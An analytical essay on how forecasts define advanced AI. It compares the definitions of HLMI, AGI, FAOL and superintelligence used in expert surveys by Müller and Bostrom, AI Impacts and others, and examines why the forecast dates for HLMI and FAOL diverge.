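# Names and definitions for advanced AI in forecasts, from HLMI and AGI to universal intelligence

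## What a definition of advanced AI has to settle

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people use intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Forecasts of advanced AI concern machines that could do most or all of these things about as well as a person or better. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish predictions of when such machines will arrive, but they use different names for them: artificial general intelligence (AGI), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), transformative AI (TAI) and superintelligence. Some of these names have several definitions, and a predicted date is of little use to a reader who does not know which event the forecaster meant.

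Most of the definitions start from a contrast between narrow and general AI. A narrow system does one task or one family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was narrow, and so was AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals at the board game Go. A system can outperform people at a task without being general. Both programs rank at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on the scale reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), and *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that ordinary software already far outdoes people at multiplying large numbers. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a system is narrow because people have to re-tune it for each task. A general system would handle a wide range of tasks without that help.

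Researchers disagree about how wide a range of tasks an AI must handle to count as general. Most forecasters take "general" to mean roughly as broad as a human being. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that humans are specialists too, good at what evolution selected for and poor at much else. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who is weak next to the best chess programs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has answered that the brain is general in another sense, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people's time and memory are limited, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by naming the tasks they mean.

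A forecast such as "human-level AI by 2035" can't turn out true or false until someone settles which borderline cases count as human-level. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page from AI Impacts, a Californian group that surveys AI researchers, gives the example of an AI that replaces all hairdressers with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. If that AI is not human-level, machines could replace every worker before human-level AI arrives. If it is, someone has to decide how much worse the haircuts could get before it no longer counts.

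### Six choices

Suppose a company builds an AI system that does the desk work of an ordinary accountant equally well. The system consists of four separate programs and costs three times an accountant's pay to run. It has no clients because the law requires a human to sign company accounts. A forecaster had predicted that "AI will be able to do accountants' work" by this year. Whether the forecast was correct depends on whether its definition of "able" limits the cost, requires a single system, or requires actual use.

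That depends first on which tasks count. The system keeps books and prepares tax returns, but it cannot walk round a warehouse and count the stock, as accountants sometimes must. If the forecast meant all of an accountant's tasks, it has failed. AI Impacts considers "all" too high a bar in general, because a few diners who insist on a human waiter could keep a machine from fully competing for that job, with little practical effect. "Most" allows such exceptions but is vague, since a share of tasks could be measured by the number of tasks, the hours worked or the wages paid. Other definitions cover only cognitive tasks. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts a plausible threshold for AGI at "most economically useful cognitive work", which would not require the accounting system to count stock in a warehouse. The same person will give a later date for all tasks than for all cognitive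 tasks if they expect robots to lag behind software.

A definition must also say which human the machine has to match or beat. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used "a typical human" in their poll of experts. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the 90th-percentile professional, and some forecasting models use the best human experts. The accounting system meets only the lowest of these standards. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the more basic objection that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. This objection counts against the bare phrase but has less force against a standard that names an occupation and a percentile, because one could at least test such people.

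AI Impacts also points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first human-level machine would in practice look superhuman. Machines' abilities are uneven, so by the time one matches a person at its weakest skill, it will be far better than a person at many others. Much of what people predict about human-level AI could therefore happen before any machine meets the definition.

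A definition has to settle whether cost counts. AI Impacts distinguishes human level "at any cost" from human level "at human cost", and holds that they matter for different questions. An employer deciding whether to replace staff cares about the price. But a very expensive machine could still alarm the public, or cause harm by acquiring resources illicitly, so "at any cost" is the relevant sense for those worries. The invented accounting system, at three times human pay, meets only the "at any cost" standard. A definition may also set a limit between the two. The Forecasting Research Institute allows an AI system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, so the accounting system would be within its limit.

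A definition also has to settle whether machines must only be able to do the work (feasibility) or people must actually use them to do it (adoption). The invented accounting system has no users, so it can meet only the first standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in its definitions. An individual task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to, and respondents were to ignore whether it would choose to. The accounting system easily passes this test.

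One reason to define advanced AI by what is feasible, rather than by what has been adopted, is that adoption depends on much besides the machine. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that a group of Google DeepMind researchers think deployment should not be a criterion for AGI, because laws, ethical objections and safety concerns can hold back a technically able system. However, outsiders can observe adoption through sales and payroll records, whereas a capability may first exist inside the company that developed it, where nobody else can check.

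Definitions also differ on whether a single system must do everything. The definition used by Grace and colleagues requires only that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it, so each job could have a separate machine. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires one commercially available system that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A set of specialist programs could therefore satisfy the first definition but not the second. The four accounting programs raise the same problem, because whether they count as one system or four depends on how tightly the company has joined them.

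Finally, a definition has to settle who decides whether a system meets it. If a company announces that its system can do accountants' work, the accountants' professional body will probably deny it. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor Grace and colleagues name a judge in their definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its own panel decide. Online forecasting platforms, where people earn scores or money for being right, publish resolution criteria, the rules by which someone will later judge whether the forecast event has happened. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) expect the platforms' dates to be too early, because rules that a judge can apply have to be concrete, and concrete rules describe something narrower and easier to achieve than "AGI"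 in the broad sense.

### Functional and cognitive definitions

Most definitions in forecasting are functional, meaning they define the event by the work machines do or the effects they have, regardless of what happens inside them. HLMI is defined by work, since a machine qualifies by doing human jobs, and so is AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work". TAI is defined by effects, as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, lists world economic growth of 10% as another marker of this kind.

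A machine can meet one kind of functional definition and fail to meet the other. The accounting system does the work but has had no effect. If the law had been different, the same system, with no more capability, might have emptied half the accountancy offices in the country. Forecasting effects therefore partly means predicting what legislators, investors and customers will do, and someone who knows a great deal about AI may know little about them.

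A cognitive definition defines the event by the mental abilities, or the level of intelligence, that a system must have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses as its landmark a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and lists capabilities to test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated individual and describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It leaves out motor skills and touch, which it treats as belonging to the body rather than the mind. It also disclaims any direct prediction of automation. That caution seems right, because the accounting system might do its job for years and still fail a cognitive test because it cannot learn a second trade, while a system that passed might not know how to close a set of accounts.

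A definition that covers "most cognitive work" is still functional, despite the word "cognitive", because it depends on whether the work gets done. Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish systems that can already do a task from systems that can learn to do it. Definitions based on learning are mostly meant to describe what intelligence is, and few forecasters have used them to forecast a date.

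Superintelligence is a level beyond all of these. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), made the comparison with "the best human brains" and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. It left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, so a network of computers could qualify. A company or the scientific community could not. Each can do things that no individual can, but neither is an intellect, and both are worse than a single brain in many fields. Bostrom remarked, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Both definitions set a very high level of cognitive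 performance and leave out cost, adoption and who does the judging.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Feasibility and adoption are two points in a longer process, which Sarma and colleagues divide into three stages. The first, capability, begins when an AI system first has a given capability, probably inside the company that made the system. The second, deployment, comes when widely used products and workflows include that capability. The third, societal transformation, begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

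Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right despite the apparent contradiction, because the researcher is predicting the first stage and the economist the third. Sarma and colleagues think this pattern is common, with computer scientists tending to forecast capabilities and economists the effects of those capabilities.

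The time between the stages is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could spread faster, because software can spread quickly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and very capable AI might help to deploy itself. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about the third stage, since trying a free program is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around it. Distinguishing the stages also doesn't settle every dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe in the same report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still disagree after agreeing on a definition.

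RAND discloses that language models, AI programs that generate text, drafted most of its report, and that its researchers directed, checked and revised the drafts. The report still contains at least one error on this subject. It describes "full automation of labor", an event in the survey by Grace and colleagues, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents that deployment was not required.

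### What the dates mean

Forecasters usually assign probabilities to years rather than name a single year. Newspapers usually quote the 50% year, by which the event has an even chance of having happened, according to a forecaster or a combined forecast. The other half of the probability covers all later years and the possibility that the event never happens. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a different analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

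The wording of a question can also change the forecast year, even when the event is the same. This is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the others fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The second group's 50% year for HLMI was twice as far in the future. The researchers do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight when combining them.

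## High-level machine intelligence in the poll by Müller and Bostrom

In 2012, Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at the University of Oxford, ran the poll of experts that popularised the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). Experts had been polled about human-like machines since 1972, but each earlier poll described the arrival of such machines differently, and some of the wordings had problems that the new term was meant to avoid.

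### Earlier wordings

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computer with "intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results a year later without defining the phrase. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom reprint the figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people.

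AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, marked fifty years since the workshop there that launched the field. Participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording is close to that of the proposal for the 1956 workshop, according to which a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays doubts about this result, since many of the voters were probably students and some may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness.

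Another vote on the same day suggests that the wording mattered. Participants also estimated when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought". Only 21% chose "never", and about half expected it within 50 years, compared with fewer than one in five for "every other aspect". The comparison is imperfect because only 89 people voted and understanding how to build something comes before building it. Still, some people who voted "never" on the broader question may have been objecting to the word "every".

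Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked about concrete milestones instead. They surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who work directly towards general AI. For three of these milestones, the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam (for children of about nine), 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize.

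Some respondents asked which Turing test the researchers meant. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers told them to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might get through a five-minute one with tricks. Respondents also disagreed about which milestone would come first. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel's (2010) magazine summary of the survey, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, reports that one expert thought Nobel-quality research would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass for human. Another thought a machine might pass the school exam with better language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a child.

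Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, went back to a general definition. They asked conference participants about "human-level machine intelligence", a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Among the 35 replies, the median year for a 50% chance of such a machine was 2050. They already abbreviated their term to HLMI.

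### Three reasons for a new definition

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire defined a high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a definition that needed no long explanation and would not put off any group of experts.

The definition is based on behaviour. Experts do not agree on what intelligence is, or on whether one scale can measure it. Suppose two researchers expect exactly the same machines in 2040, but one of them believes that intelligence requires consciousness. Asked when machines will be intelligent, that researcher might answer "never" and the other "2040". The poll would then record a disagreement about AI progress, although the two disagree only about the meaning of a word. Asking about professions avoids this problem. Müller and Bostrom add that a machine that met their definition could very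 likely also pass the Turing test.

They also avoided the phrase "human-level", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance. Experts who dislike a question may not answer it, and if most of these are sceptics, the remaining forecasts will be too early. But the definition still compares machines with "a typical human", which would not satisfy anyone who objected to the comparison itself.

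Finally, Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they thought the existing ones, among them "artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "cognitive system", belonged to particular groups or opinions. In 2012 only a small minority of AI researchers pursued general AI directly, and they usually called it AGI. A researcher who thought little of that minority might have thrown away a questionnaire about AGI, or given late dates to show disapproval, while a supporter might have been keen to take part. A new term would give neither of them a reason to react this way. The term was only partly new, however, because Bostrom had used HLMI a year earlier to mean "human-level machine intelligence".

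The rest of the material was less neutral than the term. The questionnaire was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and one question offered "existential catastrophe" as a possible outcome. The invitation to the most-cited researchers said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients could easily guess what interested the senders.

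### The four groups and their answers

Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. One group had participated in a 2011 conference on the Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI) and were mostly theorists, often critical of large claims about AI. Another had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. The other two were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI whom they could reach.

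Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, or ticked "never". They also estimated how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions (the poll's version of superintelligence) within 2 years and within 30 years.

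| Group | Invited | Replied | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year | Median probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2092 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2073 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2097 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2072 | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2081 | 75% |

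The overall mean is 41 years later than the median because a few respondents gave very late years (the form allowed any year up to 5000), which raise a mean much more than a median. Neither figure includes the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% year.

The overall median of 2040 is also the median of the AGI group, while the medians of the other three groups fall between 2048 and 2050. People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but sent 42% of the replies. The average of the four group medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047. Müller and Bostrom partly allow for the AGI group's overrepresentation by giving the result as "2040–2050" in their summary.

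The AGI group had an even larger influence on the answers about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom write in their summary that experts expect it less than 30 years after HLMI, and the overall median of 75% supports that. But the most-cited authors gave it only a 50% chance. Respondents in all groups thought superintelligence within two years of HLMI was unlikely, with an overall median of 10%.

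### What "most professions" and "a typical human" left open

Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most existing professions or the professions that most working people are in. A machine that could handle only a few very large occupations, such as shop work and driving, could do the jobs of a great many workers but not most occupations.

Some respondents found further problems, which are recorded in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. An anonymous respondent asked whether a system designed for a single profession would qualify. If so, HLMI might already exist, depending on how finely one divides human work, since "scientist" could be one profession or hundreds, including "nuclear fission researcher". Mark Bishop could imagine machines reaching the standard in several separate, tightly specified professions, but not in most professions at once.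 He wrote that this forced him to answer "never". The robotics researcher Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that new professions appear all the time, so the list will have changed completely before any machine can be measured against it.

One expert wrote back that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and agreed to take part only after some persuasion. The term does pose a real difficulty, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner. On a literal reading, a machine could match a typical human at these professions while being useless at them. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, which is a much higher standard.

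### Whether the neutral term removed the bias

Response rates ranged from 10% to 65% across the four groups, which suggests that the wording did not make them equally willing to reply. The two groups with the highest rates had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the authors think this familiarity affected the rates. The PT-AI group's rate supports this explanation, because its members were often critical of AI but still replied more often than the most-cited authors did. The Greek group's low rate may also be partly due to its invitation being sent through a mailing list rather than by personal email.

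The term "high-level machine intelligence" may have kept some sceptics from dropping out, but there is no way to tell from the poll, because everyone received the same wording. Testing this would have required sending a version about "AGI" or "human-level AI" to a random half of each group and comparing the replies.

At least one prominent sceptic, the philosopher and long-standing AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part. Dreyfus, who had been a main speaker at the PT-AI conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided, so a more careful name for the stage before superintelligence was unlikely to persuade him. Tom Ziemke, who did take part, complained that later questions made people who did not believe in HLMI assume that it would exist.

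To find out what the non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the PT-AI participant's answer fell between that group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents would have given later dates, but admit that the sample is too small for confidence. If strong objections to the whole subject kept people from answering, the 25 who refused twice are the most likely to have had them, and the sample leaves them out.

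Müller and Bostrom also drop their caution about "human-level" in their conclusion, where they write that AI systems will probably "reach overall human ability by 2040-50". The respondents had given dates for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, and such machines could still be far behind people at other things.

### Later definitions under the same label

The American charity evaluator GiveWell soon adopted the term and its definition in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. Survey researchers mostly kept the term but rewrote the definition. In 2016, in the first AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues used a much stricter definition, under which machines must outdo workers at every task.

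*High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey in which GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, asked 2,000 members of the American public about machines that can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human. It told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as sitting on a jury. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the experts in the 2016 survey.

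GovAI suspected that its easier definition did not explain this 35-year gap, which it thought was too large for that. It also reported similar results from a pilot survey that it said used the 2016 definition. But the wording GovAI prints for the pilot instead describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being". That is far easier to achieve than beating workers at every task, so the pilot does not show how the public would have answered the strict question. A survey by Toby Walsh, which GovAI also cites, is better evidence that the public expects these machines sooner. Its median expert gave a 50% chance by 2061, and its median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039.

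Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2019 they asked 289 new respondents about "human-level machine intelligence". They also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey about "high-level machine intelligence" again, using the 2016 wording. The paper abbreviates both terms as HLMI.

| Survey | What the H stands for | Tasks | Standard | 50% year |
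|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Can substitute for humans | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | High-level | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| GovAI, 2018, US public | High-level | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new respondents | Human-level | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human paid to do the task | 2060 |
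| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, earlier respondents | High-level | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

The label is a poor guide to the definition. GovAI's "high-level" and Zhang and colleagues' "human-level" describe almost the same event, and GovAI notes that many people would call its version human-level. Müller and Bostrom's definition and the one Zhang and colleagues gave their earlier respondents are both called "high-level" but differ much more, since a machine could carry out most professions adequately and still perform worse than human workers at thousands of tasks, or cost more than they do.

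The newer wordings repair some of the faults in the 2012–13 definition. GovAI limited the list to current tasks by adding "today", which answers Pfeifer's point about new professions. Zhang and colleagues replaced "most" with a percentage and compared machines with people who are paid to do the task, so the standard for surgery is a surgeon. They also specified that machines need only do the tasks "collectively", so a set of specialised systems would count.

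These changes make it hard to follow opinion over time. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method and got a 50% year of 2058. They regard the new figure of 2060 as a sign that researchers' forecasts were stable. But the new respondents were forecasting an easier event, with fewer tasks and no condition on cost, so they should have given an earlier date if they expected the same progress as the researchers of 2016. Perhaps researchers had become more cautious, or perhaps respondents paid little attention to the exact definition. The forecast of the 49 people who answered the old question twice moved from 2062 to 2076, which fits the first explanation, but with so few people the change could be chance. Zhang and colleagues did not assign the two definitions at random, so we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right.

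Zhang and colleagues, like Grace and colleagues, found that framing affected forecasts. Asking for years at fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities at fixed years, although this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested. Müller and Bostrom asked all their respondents for years at fixed probabilities, so their estimate of 2040 is probably earlier than it would have been if they had mixed the two methods.

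## Every task or every occupation in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time with researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In every round it asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast for occupations has been between 56 and 104 years later than the forecast for tasks, even though the two events sound nearly the same.

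### The two wordings

Grace and colleagues, who report the 2022 and 2023 rounds, asked one group of respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told these respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

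The other group read a two-stage definition of full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", with the same two instructions attached. FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that in every occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task" at a lower cost than people and with better results.

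Grace and colleagues do not explain "unaided", but it most naturally means without human help. On that reading, a program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct would not count, even if it saved the lawyer many hours.

"Better and more cheaply" means that a machine must beat human workers on both quality and cost. A cheap AI hairdresser that gives slightly worse haircuts fails on quality, and an AI accountant that only matches human accountants but costs three times as much fails on both. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical human at most professions, with no limit on cost. Neither AI Impacts wording specifies which workers the machines must beat, so one respondent may picture an average surgeon and another the best in the country.

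The jury exception keeps respondents from answering "never" merely because a court would reject a machine juror no matter how well it weighed evidence. Respondents decide for themselves how broadly to apply the exception. Some congregations would insist on a human priest, and some audiences on a human violinist. A respondent who doesn't apply the exception to such cases is forecasting a milestone that is harder to reach.

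"Feasibility, not adoption" means that respondents should ignore delays caused by laws, trade unions or slow adoption by customers. The FAOL wording is slightly more lenient than the HLMI wording, because it covers machines that "could be built" but do not exist yet, while "can accomplish" may require machines that already exist. Respondents who noticed this difference would have had a reason to predict an earlier date for FAOL.

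### Why the dates should nearly coincide

FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Suppose HLMI has arrived. Machines can then do each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, including examining patients, deciding whether to operate, cutting and stitching, directing a team and talking to relatives. Fitting these tasks together, for instance by breaking off a consultation when another patient starts to bleed, is also a task, so machines can do that better and more cheaply too. The same conclusion follows if the whole occupation is treated as a single long task, as the FAOL definition does when it calls an occupation "the task". This reasoning applies to every other occupation as well.

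FAOL would not imply HLMI, because people do many tasks that are nobody's job, and machines might master every occupation while still doing some of these tasks badly. So if the dates differ, FAOL should come first. A consistent forecaster would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI in every year, and the same or an earlier 50% year.

Grace and colleagues draw a slightly weaker conclusion, that HLMI either implies FAOL or suggests that FAOL is close. This allows for the possibility that turning a set of mastered tasks into a working surgeon would take further engineering. But engineering is itself a task, which machines would do better and more cheaply than people after HLMI, so the remaining work seems unlikely to take them most of a century.

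### The four rounds

| Round | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), a preliminary report, gives the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059. Both it and the later paper put HLMI 37 years away, so the different dates are probably due to rounding.

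AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The years 2042 and 2098 in the table come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's report on the results (2026). According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers also predate all developments in AI in 2025 and 2026.

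The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which ChatGPT launched. The FAOL date moved more, first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the changes from 2022 to 2023 on part of the sample and found both statistically significant. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the original two held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

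The gap between the two forecasts, shown in the last column of the table, has shrunk by nearly half since 2022, but it has grown relative to the time remaining. In 2016 researchers put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 120 years away, a little under three times as far. In 2024 the forecasts were 18 years for HLMI and 74 for FAOL, about four times as far.

The 2023 forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Those dates are only ten years apart, but FAOL is again more than three times as far from 2023 as HLMI.

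### How AI Impacts gets a year from the answers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that most questions go to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should be similar, including in their views on AI. The groups are also large, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction four times in a row. Few people skipped questions. The most skipped question, which was in the FAOL set, asked when machines could do an AI researcher's job, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

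The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale. Every such curve starts at zero probability in the present and climbs towards 100%. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives to the event happening within t years, the combined forecast for n respondents is the plain average:

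F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The year in which F(t) reaches 50% may differ from the year a typical researcher would choose. Suppose three people give HLMI a 90%, a 30% and a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so 2040 is the group's 50% year, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then.

The curves matter most for late dates. About half the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so in 2023 they gave no opinion on any year after about 2073. The HLMI date of 2047 falls inside that range, but the FAOL date of 2116 is more than forty years past it, where these respondents' curves use the gamma formula to extrapolate from their earlier answers. A gamma curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that the event may never happen. I would therefore not put much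 weight on the exact size of the 69-year gap. But there is certainly a gap, since the two forecasts reach 10% probability a decade apart, well within the years people answered about.

### What could cause the gap

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts", and Portfolio reports that the researchers were still unsure after the 2024 round. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether researchers really expect AI to do everything better than people and then go unused for generations, even while AIs do the AI research.

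Probably few of them expect that. The HLMI and FAOL dates come from different people, so nobody had to reconcile the two. Another survey question comes closer to what researchers think would happen after HLMI. Respondents estimated the chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, and the median answer in 2023 was 60%. Apart from the condition on cost, that is a much higher standard than FAOL. So it is hard to read the 69 years as a delay that researchers foresee.

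If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is by definition a framing effect, since only the presentation differs. The effect would be large, but people's answers about unfamiliar events can shift enormously. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts cautions that it knows of only one observation of this effect. Calling the gap a framing effect also doesn't explain which part of the presentation changed the answers.

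One possible explanation for the later FAOL dates is the order of the questions. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and gave dates for it too. Someone who has just given a very late date for nursery teachers, for example, can hardly give an early date for all occupations. The HLMI group wasn't asked to do this and may never have looked for the hardest task.

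If this explanation is right, the FAOL answers could be the more careful ones, because a forecast about every task or occupation depends on the hardest one to automate. The dates they give could also be too late, because people asked to find the last occupation look for reasons why a job might resist automation and may give those reasons too much weight.

The results for single occupations fit this explanation. Respondents in 2023 expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable by about the mid-2030s, around the same time as many of the tasks in the survey. So asking about jobs is not enough to make respondents give dates in the next century. They gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers, and the latest date for FAOL.

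Another difference between the two questions is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People forecasting FAOL may therefore have allowed for wars, pandemics or an economic collapse, which would make their forecast dates later.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the gap. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance of a disruption that permanently prevents full automation. Her overall forecast reaches 50% when her forecast without disruption reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The combined HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two percentage points a year. At that pace the extra 12.5 points take about six years, and at a quarter of that pace they take 25. A 69-year gap would require researchers to think a lasting disruption far more likely than 20%, or the HLMI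 curve to flatten almost completely after 2047.

Finally, "task" and "occupation" may bring different things to mind. AI researchers deal with tasks every day. These usually have a clear input, a clear output and a score, and machines have often beaten people at them. An occupation suggests a person who is responsible for something, deals with clients and copes with whatever comes up. It may also bring to mind licences and employers, which respondents were told to ignore but may have found hard to ignore. If so, some people forecasting HLMI left out the messy parts of work, and some people forecasting FAOL took adoption into account.

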